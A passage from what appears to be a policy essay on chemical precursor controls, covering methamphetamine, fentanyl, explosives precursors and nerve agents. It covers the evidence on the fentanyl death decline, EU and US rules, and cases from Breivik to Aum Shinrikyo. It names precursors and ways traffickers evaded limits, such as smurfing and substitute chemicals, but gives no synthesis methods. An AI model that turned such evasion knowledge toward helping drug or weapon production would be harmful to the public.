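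Comparing cocaine prices across countries could settle much of this. The world's cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 American rule caused a serious shortage of an essential chemical for producers, prices should have jumped in Europe and Australia as well. Until someone has checked, the rule is weak evidence that a control's effect can last for years. The 1995 shortage is much firmer evidence for an effect that lasts for months, because two sets of researchers found the same thing and the supply chain was short.

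### Who carries the burden

Pharmacy limits on pseudoephedrine apply to people with colds as well as to methamphetamine makers. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes a 2006 federal law that limits each customer to nine grams a month. Methamphetamine makers got round the limit by sending many people to buy small legal amounts and then pooling them, a practice known as smurfing. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then began to rise again, partly because of smurfing.

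One answer to smurfing is to link pharmacies' records so that buyers can't evade purchase limits by going from shop to shop. Queensland, Australia, began doing this in 2005 with a system called Project STOP. The results were hard to interpret. Detections of methamphetamine laboratories rose after 90% of pharmacies had joined, perhaps because police practice had changed, and methamphetamine kept arriving from abroad.

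Many manufacturers also replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which is of no use to methamphetamine makers. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study from Western Australia, cites research that found phenylephrine less effective against a blocked nose. The harm to each person is small, but a very large number of people catch colds.

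*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) argues that the controls' benefits probably outweighed their burdens at first. (This is Scott Cunningham, not the James Cunningham of the cocaine studies.) The benefits then shrank as illegal producers adapted, while lawful buyers could not adapt and remained burdened. In terms of Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff, the share of misuses that the rule stops falls each year, but the burden on legitimate use stays the same. A control that passes the test when a legislature adopts it can therefore fail a decade later, even if its text is unchanged. This is an argument for giving such rules an expiry date or a regular review, although traffickers' return to pseudoephedrine since 2022 is a reason for care before repealing one.

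The biggest gap in the evidence concerns enforcement. None of the 26 studies in the 2025 review discusses in any depth how strictly officials applied the rules. A law might work because honest companies obey it and the chemical becomes harder to find, or it might work only where inspectors read the records and close down companies that cheat. The large effects of the 1995 and 2007 closures suggest the second explanation. Most controls also combined several measures, such as licences, records, storage rules and purchase limits, and the studies treat each combination as a single event, so they don't separate the effects of each measure. A government that copied the 1989 act word for word might not get the same results, because those results may have depended on how the act was enforced.

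## Fentanyl precursors and China's controls

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for anaesthesia and severe pain. Two milligrams can kill an adult, so smugglers can supply a large market with small parcels. According to *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), it began to drive up American overdose deaths in 2015, coming at first directly from China and later from Mexico, where producers made it with Chinese precursors. By 2023 synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year. Deaths then fell steeply, and some researchers partly credit Chinese action against chemical sellers. If they are right, that action has probably saved more lives than any other precursor control.

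### Banning a family of drugs

Laws that ban drugs by name have the same weakness as precursor lists, because a chemist can change a small part of a molecule and sell the result legally. China closed this gap for fentanyl in May 2019, when it defined "fentanyl-related substances" by their chemical structure. Any new variant that fits the definition is illegal from the day someone makes it.

The ban seems to have done what it was meant to do. Liu (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* that before 2019 American officials worried mainly about finished fentanyl shipped from China. Afterwards the risk moved to precursors, which Chinese firms sold to Mexican groups that made the drug themselves.

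Precursors are harder to ban by family because many of them also go into medicines, pesticides and plastics, so a broad definition would catch much lawful trade. Governments have mostly listed them one at a time, and producers have responded as methamphetamine makers did. UNODC's *An expanding synthetic drugs market* (2020) reports that producers switched to unlisted precursors after the United Nations put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017.

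China took most of its later measures around the time of a meeting between the U.S. and Chinese presidents. The dates below come from Liu and the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

| In force or announced | China's measure | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Ban on fentanyl-related substances as a family | Agreed during the first Trump administration |
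| November 2023 | Official warning to companies that sell drug-making chemicals | Just after Biden and Xi met in San Francisco |
| September 2024 | Control of seven more substances, three of them fentanyl precursors | Joint working group active since January |
| July 2025 | Control of two more fentanyl precursors | American tariffs over fentanyl since February |
| November 2025 | Permits for exports of 13 chemicals to the US, Mexico and Canada | After Trump and Xi met in South Korea |
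| May 2026 | Three more chemicals on the permit list, and a warning about eight others | After they met in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Two more chemicals, making 18 | Days before they met again |

Liu warned that a longer list proves little until it leads to refused permits, customs seizures, prosecutions and closed firms, and the public record contains few of these. One example is the case of Hubei Aoks, a chemical company that American prosecutors indicted in 2024. China told the prosecutors that it had made its own arrests and dissolved the firm.

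### The evidence for a fentanyl shortage

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper in Science, asked whether a sudden shortage could explain a substantial part of the fall in deaths. Fatal overdoses from synthetic opioids had risen more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had dropped by over a third. (Liu gives 72,776 deaths for the calendar year 2023, so the peak is probably a 12-month total ending partway through it.)

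Traffickers do not publish production figures, so the researchers combined several indirect measures, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. One was the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by law enforcement, which fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price.

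Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) reports that the street price did not rise, and suggests that demand fell along with supply. But when powder gets weaker and its price stays the same, the fentanyl in it becomes more expensive. If powder costs $100 per gram, the fentanyl in it costs $400 per pure gram at 25% purity and about $909 at 11%.

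Fentanyl seizures also fell, by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. These figures end before Trump returned to office, so his administration's transfer of agents to immigration work can't explain them, though a drug enforcement official told Inter-American Dialogue that it was part of the reason seizures were down.

The researchers then counted Reddit posts that mentioned a "drought" in forums about fentanyl and heroin, and checked by hand that the writers meant fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023 and kept growing until moderators temporarily banned the subject. When the ban ended in mid-2024, complaints surged again.

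Canada provided a comparison because criminals there mostly make their own fentanyl, so trouble at the Mexican border or inside a Mexican cartel should not have affected their supply. Yet Canadian opioid deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with ambulance calls and hospital admissions, and dealers started to replace fentanyl with chemically related drugs. Producers in Canada and Mexico both bought precursors from China, which suggested a shortage of Chinese precursors.

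### Why the link to China is only possible

Vangelov and colleagues wrote only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Stobbe (2026), in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*, described the paper as "a bit speculative" and quoted one of its authors, Peter Reuter, as saying "we thought we could make a case". Outsiders know little about what Chinese officials did in 2023, and no comparable market without Chinese precursors served as a control.

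The timing is also a problem, because deaths began falling months before Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), Keith Humphreys, another author, suggested that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Felbab-Brown replied that relations were still tense that summer and that Beijing would have wanted to advertise its efforts. Her objection is strong, because a concession is worth more in a negotiation if the other side knows about it.

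China's new precursor lists fit the dates even less well, because the first took effect in September 2024, after purity had fallen to about 11%. If China caused the shortage, it did so through warnings, inspections and closures under existing rules. The Chinese embassy says the government shut 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. An employee of a chemical maker in Hubei told the Inquirer that some firms had left the business, but that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble".

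American criminal charges fit the dates better. According to Liu, the Justice Department charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023 with conspiracies involving fentanyl precursors. The charges came a few weeks before Reddit users began to complain and could have frightened other sellers, although nobody has shown that they did.

### The challenge to the purity figures

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the purity analysis for four regions of the United States. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. Between July 2022 and September 2023, national purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months, the fentanyl death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose by 9% in the West.

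They then removed the trends from both series and tested whether unexpected changes in purity came with unexpected changes in deaths in the same month. While purity was rising, they found at most a modest link in the West. While purity was falling, the link was statistically significant only in the Northeast and Midwest. Two series that rise and fall in the same years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The original paper had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but Dasgupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between deaths and consumer price inflation.

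The purity figures may also be unreliable. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated its testing on seizures above 800 grams, and wholesale powder is usually purer than what people buy on the street. Part of the 2023 peak may therefore reflect which seizures the agency chose to test.

All this seriously weakens the purity evidence, but it weakens the idea of a shortage less. Each test covered only 12 or 15 months, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The DEA's choice of samples also did not affect Reddit posts or Canadian hospitals. From October 2023 to September 2024, the fentanyl death rate fell by 44% to 49% in all four regions. Purely local causes would probably have produced more varied declines.

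The timing of the decline is a better objection. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, reports that deaths peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states, including 25 where they peaked in 2020 or 2021. A shortage in 2023 can't have started a decline that was already under way. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, accept that deaths had already peaked in some states, but point out that the decline then sped up there and began in states where deaths had still been rising. Most likely, a shortage deepened a decline that also had other causes.

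### Treatment, naloxone and other explanations

Americans have been able to buy naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, without a prescription since 2023, but an early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Midgette and Reuter also found that ambulance calls involving naloxone fell from between 32,000 and 37,000 a month in 2022 to between 23,000 and 26,000 by 2025, while the share of patients who had received it before the ambulance arrived rose only from 16% to 20%. This suggests that fewer people were overdosing, not just that bystanders were saving more of them. Ambulance records miss anyone whose friends revived them without calling for help, so they may understate what naloxone achieved.

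Treatment is a weaker explanation. In January 2023 Congress abolished a special registration for doctors who prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers each month rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 over the first year, but the number of patients hardly changed.

Synthetic opioid deaths fell by 34% between 2023 and 2024, and the earlier deaths of the people most likely to overdose seem to explain only part of that fall. An official survey estimated that 816,000 Americans used fentanyl in 2023, and about 70,000 had died the year before. Even if nobody new had started, deaths on that scale would shrink the group by only about 9% a year. Midgette and Reuter think the survey greatly undercounts users, which would make the effect smaller. The effect could be larger if deaths were heavily concentrated among a small group at very high risk.

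In a related argument, described in a 2026 Cato Institute commentary, the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal think the pandemic pushed deaths above a long-run trend and that the fall was partly a return to it. However, *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) found that deaths in 2024 went well below that trend. A general recovery from the pandemic should also have reduced deaths from other drugs, but according to Midgette and Reuter, overdose deaths without fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. The main cause of the fall was therefore probably specific to fentanyl.

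A Mexican cartel could have caused a shortage by deciding to make less fentanyl or by becoming unable to make it. The Sinaloa cartel's internal war disrupted its operations, but the war began in the second half of 2024, about a year too late to have started the decline. A decision by a Mexican cartel also would not easily explain the decline in Canada.

Xylazine, a veterinary sedative, is a more promising explanation for the decline in deaths. It was found in about 20% of fentanyl powder samples in early 2022 and almost 40% within two years, and it spread from east to west, as the decline did. It causes severe skin wounds and a poor high. In a study of two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people who had recently survived an overdose said they had cut down, stopped or changed how they took the drug. Dealers short of fentanyl also have a reason to bulk it out with a sedative, so the spread of xylazine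 may be partly a consequence of the shortage.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker drugs do not mean fewer drugs, because dealers may sell as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each. That is true of the number of bags, but dealers would have had to sell more than twice as much powder to keep the total amount of fentanyl the same while purity fell from 25% to 11%. Filter also points out, as Vangelov and colleagues did, that people who post on Reddit are not typical of fentanyl users.

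Filter's other complaint is that when one drug becomes scarce, others may replace it. After Australia's heroin supply collapsed around 2000, opioid deaths fell by 60%, but methamphetamine use increased. Reuter told the magazine that a fair reading of the Australian case would still show substantial benefits. Neither side can yet settle whether a fentanyl shortage would have similar benefits, because that depends on which drugs replace fentanyl.

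### New suppliers, chemicals and opioids

Caulkins, who doubted the cocaine result and co-wrote the fentanyl paper, has said he is puzzled that traffickers did not quickly find another source. There are signs that some have since found one. ChinaTechNews' *The Surat Link to US Fentanyl Crisis* (2026) describes two cases from Gujarat, a centre of India's chemical industry. In one, Bhavesh Lathia of Raxuter Chemicals pleaded guilty to distributing precursors, which were shipped under false labels. In the other, prosecutors accuse two people of forging certificates to obtain chemicals and sending the chemicals to a company in Guatemala linked to a Mexican cartel. Two cases don't show how much of the trade has moved, but Reuter and his colleagues think new sources may explain why the fall in American deaths has slowed.

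The Guatemalan route also points to a weakness in China's export permits. Sellers need a permit only to ship the chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, so a buyer in another country could receive them without one and pass them on.

Traffickers can also get around the list by using substitute chemicals. Martinez (2026), in *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply*, blames designer precursors for weakening the controls. China seems aware of the problem, because it has begun to warn companies about chemicals it does not yet control. It named eight in May 2026 and two more in September, according to China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026). China can issue such warnings more quickly than a ban, and they burden lawful traders less, but sellers willing to take the risk can ignore them.

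Traffickers can also give up fentanyl altogether, since a ban on one family of opioids gives chemists a reason to move to another. Nitazenes are a separate family of potent opioids, made from different precursors, and the Cato commentary notes that they are appearing more often in toxicology reports. China's 2019 definition covers fentanyl broadly but does not include nitazenes.

So far, no substitute has brought total deaths back to their old level. Dasgupta reports that about 66,937 Americans died of overdoses in the 12 months to April 2026, 40.5% fewer than at the peak in August 2023. Synthetic opioid deaths fell by about another 20% in 2025, to a provisional 38,084. But Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths rose in the year to March 2026.

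The newest evidence on potency comes from urine tests of people in addiction treatment, which avoid the DEA's sampling problem. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) found that between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. In the West, they fell by 59% up to the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268%, to about 50% above their level before the shortage.

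Over roughly the same period, powder, which is usually stronger, replaced counterfeit pills at many fatal overdose scenes in the West. The Western rebound began around the time China's new precursor controls took effect and continued as the list of controlled precursors grew. The controls may still be reducing supply elsewhere, but they have not kept strong fentanyl out of the West.

### A control in another country's hands

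Selling fentanyl was a serious crime in the United States throughout the 25-fold rise in deaths. Vangelov and colleagues, quoted in Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses*, conclude from this that controlling supply need not involve mass arrests of dealers. Like the British review of drug strategy, they see little evidence that tougher domestic enforcement makes drugs scarcer.

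If a precursor shortage did cut deaths, the decisive change happened among chemical sellers in China, far from the users and dealers whom American law punishes. Those sellers had little to fear from American courts unless they travelled, and only Beijing could make their conviction much more likely. Beijing also used punishment, arresting about 300 people after the 2023 summit. The input rule and the prosecutions probably worked together, as they did in the methamphetamine closures of 1995 and 2007.

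China has thousands of precursor producers, so production was not a chokepoint in the usual sense, but one government had authority over all of them and could inspect, license or close them. Driscoll (2026) notes in a University of Maryland summary of the study that few countries can do this on a large scale. If the trade moves to several countries, an American president will need a deal with each of them, a difficulty that also affects export controls on AI chips.

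A deal with Beijing is fragile. Cooperation on drugs has often collapsed during other disputes, and China could relax its inspections without removing any chemicals from its control list. American researchers might be slow to notice, because the DEA stopped giving outsiders its detailed records of drug prices and purity in 2017, and death records take months to complete.

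## Explosives and nerve agents: controls aimed at rare attacks

Illegal drug makers want repeat sales, so when a control makes an ingredient scarce, they lose money for a few months, find a substitute and carry on. Some bombers and poisoners want to carry out only one attack, and expect to die in it or go to prison afterwards. The threat of punishment deters these people least, so they are the biggest risk for a government that relies on misuse rules.

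Bombers also buy ingredients differently from drug makers. A lone bomber has no smuggling network to find him another supplier, and a shop assistant may report any odd purchase to the police. But he needs to succeed only once, so a rule that blocked half of all illegal purchases might only delay him. The same rule would badly hurt a methamphetamine laboratory, which needs ingredients every week.

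### Buying chemicals under European law

Shampoos, disinfectants and printer ink can contain small amounts of explosives precursors, so governments can't ban these chemicals outright. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), only three EU countries had laws aimed at them before 2013, and six had softer measures such as voluntary codes. The first EU law, which applied from September 2014, let each country choose between banning sales to the public, requiring licences, and having shops record who bought what. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced that law in February 2021.

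The regulation has two lists of chemicals. Private individuals may not buy, bring in, possess or use those on the first list above a set concentration. They may buy those on the second, but sellers must look out for suspicious customers.

When someone asks to buy a strong form of a chemical on the first list, the supplier must find out whether it is for personal or business use. The supplier must normally refuse a sale for personal use, but a country may license private buyers for some of the chemicals, up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority considers why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the Union. It must refuse a licence if it has reasonable doubts about the applicant's purpose. The supplier must check a licensed buyer's identity at each sale and write the amount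 on the licence.

If a buyer says the purchase is for a business, the supplier asks for identification, the firm's details and the intended use, then judges whether that use fits the firm's trade. A regular customer has to answer these questions only once a year, unless an order is unusual for that customer. The supplier keeps the answers for 18 months in case inspectors or the police want them.

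Suppliers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious purchases, whoever the customer is and whichever list the chemical is on. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, won't show identification or insists on paying with a large amount of cash. Suppliers and marketplaces have 24 hours to tell a national contact point, which must be reachable day and night. Suppliers may refuse a suspicious sale but don't have to, which presumably lets the police watch a suspect without alerting him.

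The concentration limits make this a more precise control than the American limits on cold tablets. For each chemical, the European Union considered whether a weaker form would still work for household purposes while being much less useful to a bomb maker. Where such a form exists, the rule places little burden on lawful buyers and does well on Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff.

The ban on possession also lets the police charge the owner before anyone has built a bomb, without having to prove what the owner meant to do. The regulation therefore relies on punishment too, but the punishment can apply while the offender is still buying supplies.

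### What happened after the first law

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, evaluated the 2013 law before replacing it. It found fewer precursors on the market, partly because some companies had withdrawn products. Some countries reported a large fall in police cases involving these chemicals. In 2015 a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt.

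Attackers nevertheless continued to obtain precursors, sometimes legally. The European Commission counted at least 195 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries in attacks involving homemade explosives between November 2015 and May 2017. These figures overstate the harm caused by the explosives because they include the November 2015 Paris attacks, in which gunmen killed most of the victims.

The registers were the weakest part of the law. Investigators reportedly found many cases in which terrorists had bought precursors in several places under their real names. A suicide bomber has no reason to hide his identity from a shopkeeper, and a register can't help prevent an attack unless the police see it in time. The 2019 regulation removed registration as an alternative to a ban or a licence.

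Some retailers didn't know they were selling explosives precursors, some countries did not inspect shops systematically, and online sellers often skipped the checks. Some buyers falsely claimed to be professionals. The law also left much for member states to decide. In 2018, 12 of the 28 member states banned private purchases of every restricted chemical. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 of the 27 member states as reporting a prohibition and eight as having licences for at least some chemicals.

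The deaths of 2015 and 2016 don't show that the first law was useless. Islamic State was directing and inspiring attacks in Europe in those years, and nobody knows how many more there would have been if the chemicals had been easier to buy. Estimates of how often attackers used homemade explosives also differ. The Commission wrote that they had used them in the "vast majority" of terrorist attacks in the EU, while a committee report summarised in the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018) put the share at about 40% for 2015 and 2016.

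The European Commission had until February 2026 to evaluate the stricter regulation. In its counter-terrorism agenda that month, it wrote that it was still reviewing the regulation and that terrorists remained interested in homemade explosives. It had already promised in *ProtectEU* (2025) to propose a revision during 2026. In its public consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked about the threat from alternative precursors, so officials evidently worry about displacement here too.

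The European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) cites some evidence of displacement from the EU police agency Europol. An explosive common in earlier attacks had become less common, while more people were mixing low explosives, which are generally less destructive, from other ingredients. If the controls caused this shift, they did some good even though attackers adapted. But Europol did not say that the controls caused it, and another possible cause is that Islamic State's defeat in Syria and Iraq left Europe with fewer trained bomb makers.

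The same document says that the Commission added no chemicals to the regulation and changed no limits between July 2019 and October 2023. It had considered some new substances but saw no need to act. China's list of fentanyl precursors, by contrast, has grown repeatedly. The European list may have needed fewer changes because a lone bomber is less able than a drug cartel to pay chemists to find a way around such controls.

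### The farm outside Oslo

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, set off a van bomb in Oslo's government district that killed eight people. He then killed 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya, where he surrendered to the police. A court gave him 21 years of preventive detention, which judges can extend for as long as he remains dangerous. A longer sentence would hardly have deterred him, because he had written at length about the possibility of dying or standing trial and planned to use a trial for propaganda.

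Breivik had rented a farm and registered a farming company so that he could buy fertiliser without attracting attention. Any control on fertiliser has to let farmers buy it, and to his supplier he looked like an ordinary customer. He also placed a small order with an online chemical seller in Poland. Norwegian customs officers noticed his payment through an international programme for tracking explosives precursors, and his name reached the Police Security Service in December 2010. The service did not investigate him before the attack.

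Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that the security service could have become aware of Breivik beforehand with better working methods, but found no grounds for saying it should have prevented the attack. That seems fair, because a small, lawful purchase by a man with no record of violence is a weak clue. Still, monitoring chemicals produced that clue when no misuse rule had. Police in Frankfurt acted on a similar clue four years after the attack.

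The current EU rules, which Norway also applies, would give a supplier more reason to look closely at an order. The supplier has to ask a farmer what the product is for and consider whether the order fits the farm. But the regulation counts part-time farmers as professionals and sets no minimum area of land, since otherwise it would exclude people with smallholdings. Spotting a suspicious order therefore depends largely on how well the salesman knows farming.

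### Two gaps in American law

American interest in fertiliser controls goes back to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people. The bombers used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. In late 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale. Buyers and sellers would register, the department would check them against a list of suspected terrorists, and sellers would keep records and report thefts.

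The department published a proposed rule in August 2011, less than two weeks after the Oslo attack, but more than a decade later it had not issued a final one. Farmers and dealers had objected to the cost and the paperwork. Federal law requires a licence or permit to buy finished explosives such as dynamite, but for years it had looser controls on the ingredients of the country's deadliest truck bomb.

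A separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, was meant to prevent theft and sabotage at facilities that held dangerous chemicals. These facilities had to report their chemicals, write security plans and admit inspectors. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). But Axios (2023) reported that one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023.

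The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost its powers at once. CISA wrote in its notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer inspect facilities or require them to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. The notice was still on its website more than two years later. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported that the checks for links to terrorism had also stopped. Murray wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, a post for the agency, that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

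Researchers can learn very little from the lapse as a natural experiment. If the programme had prevented one attack every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing no attack in the first three years without it would still be about 86%. Three years without an attack would therefore be likely whether the programme had been valuable or worthless. Researchers could judge California's precursor controls within months because thousands of people used methamphetamine every day. Truck bombings are too rare for that, so arguments about the controls meant to prevent them depend much more on individual cases.

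### Palm Springs and the chatbot

On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and wrecked the building. He believed that people should not be born without their consent. The FBI said he had access to a large quantity of commercially available chemicals (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

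The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes the case against Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's views. Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped large amounts of ammonium nitrate to Bartkus, paid for more a few days before the attack, and spent two weeks at Bartkus's house, where the two men ran "experiments" in the garage. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing. Poland deported him, and American agents arrested him in New York. He died in federal custody later that June, so the case never went to trial.

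Investigators also found records from an AI chat application showing that, three days before Park arrived, Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. The Justice Department did not name the application or describe its answers, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* also refers to an unnamed chatbot that the men reportedly used, so we cannot tell how much the chatbot helped. The plan was probably already under way, since Park sent the first chemicals at around the time of the research. That kind of information was also available long before chatbots.

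A misuse rule could not punish Bartkus after his death. It applied to Park, who faced up to 15 years in prison, but if the charges were true, that threat had not deterred him either. A capability rule might have made the chatbot refuse, though Bartkus could then have looked elsewhere. The unfinished ammonium nitrate rule might have required the buyer to register. A check against a terrorist list would have stopped the buyer only if he had been on it, but a record of repeated purchases could have given the police something to investigate.

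Chat records and sales records might be more useful together. Imagine a region of 10 million people in which ten are planning a bombing. In one year, 10,000 people ask a chatbot about explosives and 50,000 buy a certain precursor, and each group includes eight of the ten bombers. Someone in the first group has a 0.08% chance of being a bomber, and someone in the second has a 0.016% chance. If the two activities are unrelated, about 50 innocent people and six bombers do both. Someone in both groups therefore has about an 11% chance of being a bomber, which is high enough to justify a visit.

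In reality the two activities are related, because miners, chemistry students and fireworks makers do both, so the true figure would be lower. The police would also need access to the private conversations of thousands of innocent people, and the method works only with a hosted model.

### How Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect with thousands of followers, among them trained chemists and doctors. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, where it killed 14 and injured thousands. (Both figures include a victim who died many years later.)

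The sect made the sarin itself. It ran many businesses, and followers set up front companies that bought chemicals in bulk from ordinary suppliers. These companies didn't stand out to the suppliers because Japan had a huge chemical industry. Japan restricted exports of some nerve agent ingredients, since governments at the time worried mainly about countries such as Iraq, but buyers inside Japan faced much less scrutiny.

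Japanese law punished murder, attempted murder and preparation for murder. A law on poisons regulated trade in listed industrial chemicals. But no law specifically prohibited making or possessing sarin. In late 1994 the police found chemical traces of it near the sect's compound. To charge anyone with preparing a murder, they would have had to link the traces to particular people and show that those people meant to kill. The police were also wary of acting against a registered religious organisation.

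When the police did prepare a large raid, for 22 March 1995, they based it on a kidnapping case. The sect's leaders expected the raid and ordered the subway attack to disrupt it. The threat of arrest thus made them attack sooner. Their haste left the sarin impure, and the impurity probably saved many lives.

Japan changed its laws within weeks. One new act banned making, possessing or releasing sarin and similar substances. Another implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Japan had signed in 1993 but not yet ratified, and required permits and reports for listed chemicals. Courts later convicted sect members of preparing for murder by building the sarin plant, and in 2018 Japan executed the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 followers.

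A supporter of misuse rules could fairly answer that Japan's criminal law was incomplete. If possession of sarin had been a crime in 1994, the police could have searched the compound months earlier. But they only began to look for sarin after the attack in Matsumoto. If suppliers had been required to report bulk sales of the main ingredients, their reports could have led the police to the front companies before anyone died. A report might have achieved little by itself, since a front company can invent a plausible purpose for its purchases, but a secret factory would have been harder to explain to the police if they had visited it.

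### A treaty with a purpose test and lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states, combines the two approaches. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also be "consistent with such purposes". Inspectors can therefore draw conclusions from what they find in a warehouse, since a laboratory that studies antidotes does not need tonnes of nerve agent.

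Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this definition. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. Under the purpose test, a cylinder of chlorine is lawful at the waterworks and becomes a weapon when someone plans to gas a village with it. The test also covers poisons not yet invented.

But outsiders can't see a purpose, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The first, which has the strictest rules, contains chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Member states must declare activities involving these chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit sites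 to check the declarations.

The Convention binds governments and requires each to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies. For a private poisoner, the purpose test then works much like a misuse rule, although it applies before he has hurt anyone. The lists work like an input rule, because they put duties on companies whatever their intentions.

The Novichok agents show how the two parts differ. Soviet chemists began developing this family of nerve agents in the 1970s. Western governments had known about it since the 1990s but were reluctant to discuss it publicly, partly because would-be poisoners could also use a published list to learn which chemicals work. None of the lists included these agents when attackers used one on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July.

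The attack still broke the Convention, because the purpose test covers any poison used to kill. But the Convention had not required states to declare the agent. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok families to the first list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Ten weeks later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

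| Case | On the lists at the time? | A weapon under the purpose test? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attacks in Syria, from 2014 | No | Yes |
| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | No | Yes |
| The agent that poisoned Navalny, 2020 | No, although similar agents were | Yes |
| A listed ingredient in a front company's warehouse | Yes | Only if its purpose is unlawful, which is hard to prove |

Lists are most valuable in the last row, which is Aum Shinrikyo's case. Inspectors can check a declaration, or look into a missing one, before they know anyone's intentions. The purpose test settles the legal question in the other three cases, but it didn't prevent any of them.

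Listing the nerve agent earlier would probably not have saved Dawn Sturgess. Britain blames Russian military intelligence for the attack, and a state that hides a weapons programme will not declare it. The suspects are in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the criminal charges against them have little practical effect. Lists work better against groups like Aum that have to buy from legitimate companies.

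### Forty thousand molecules and no ingredients

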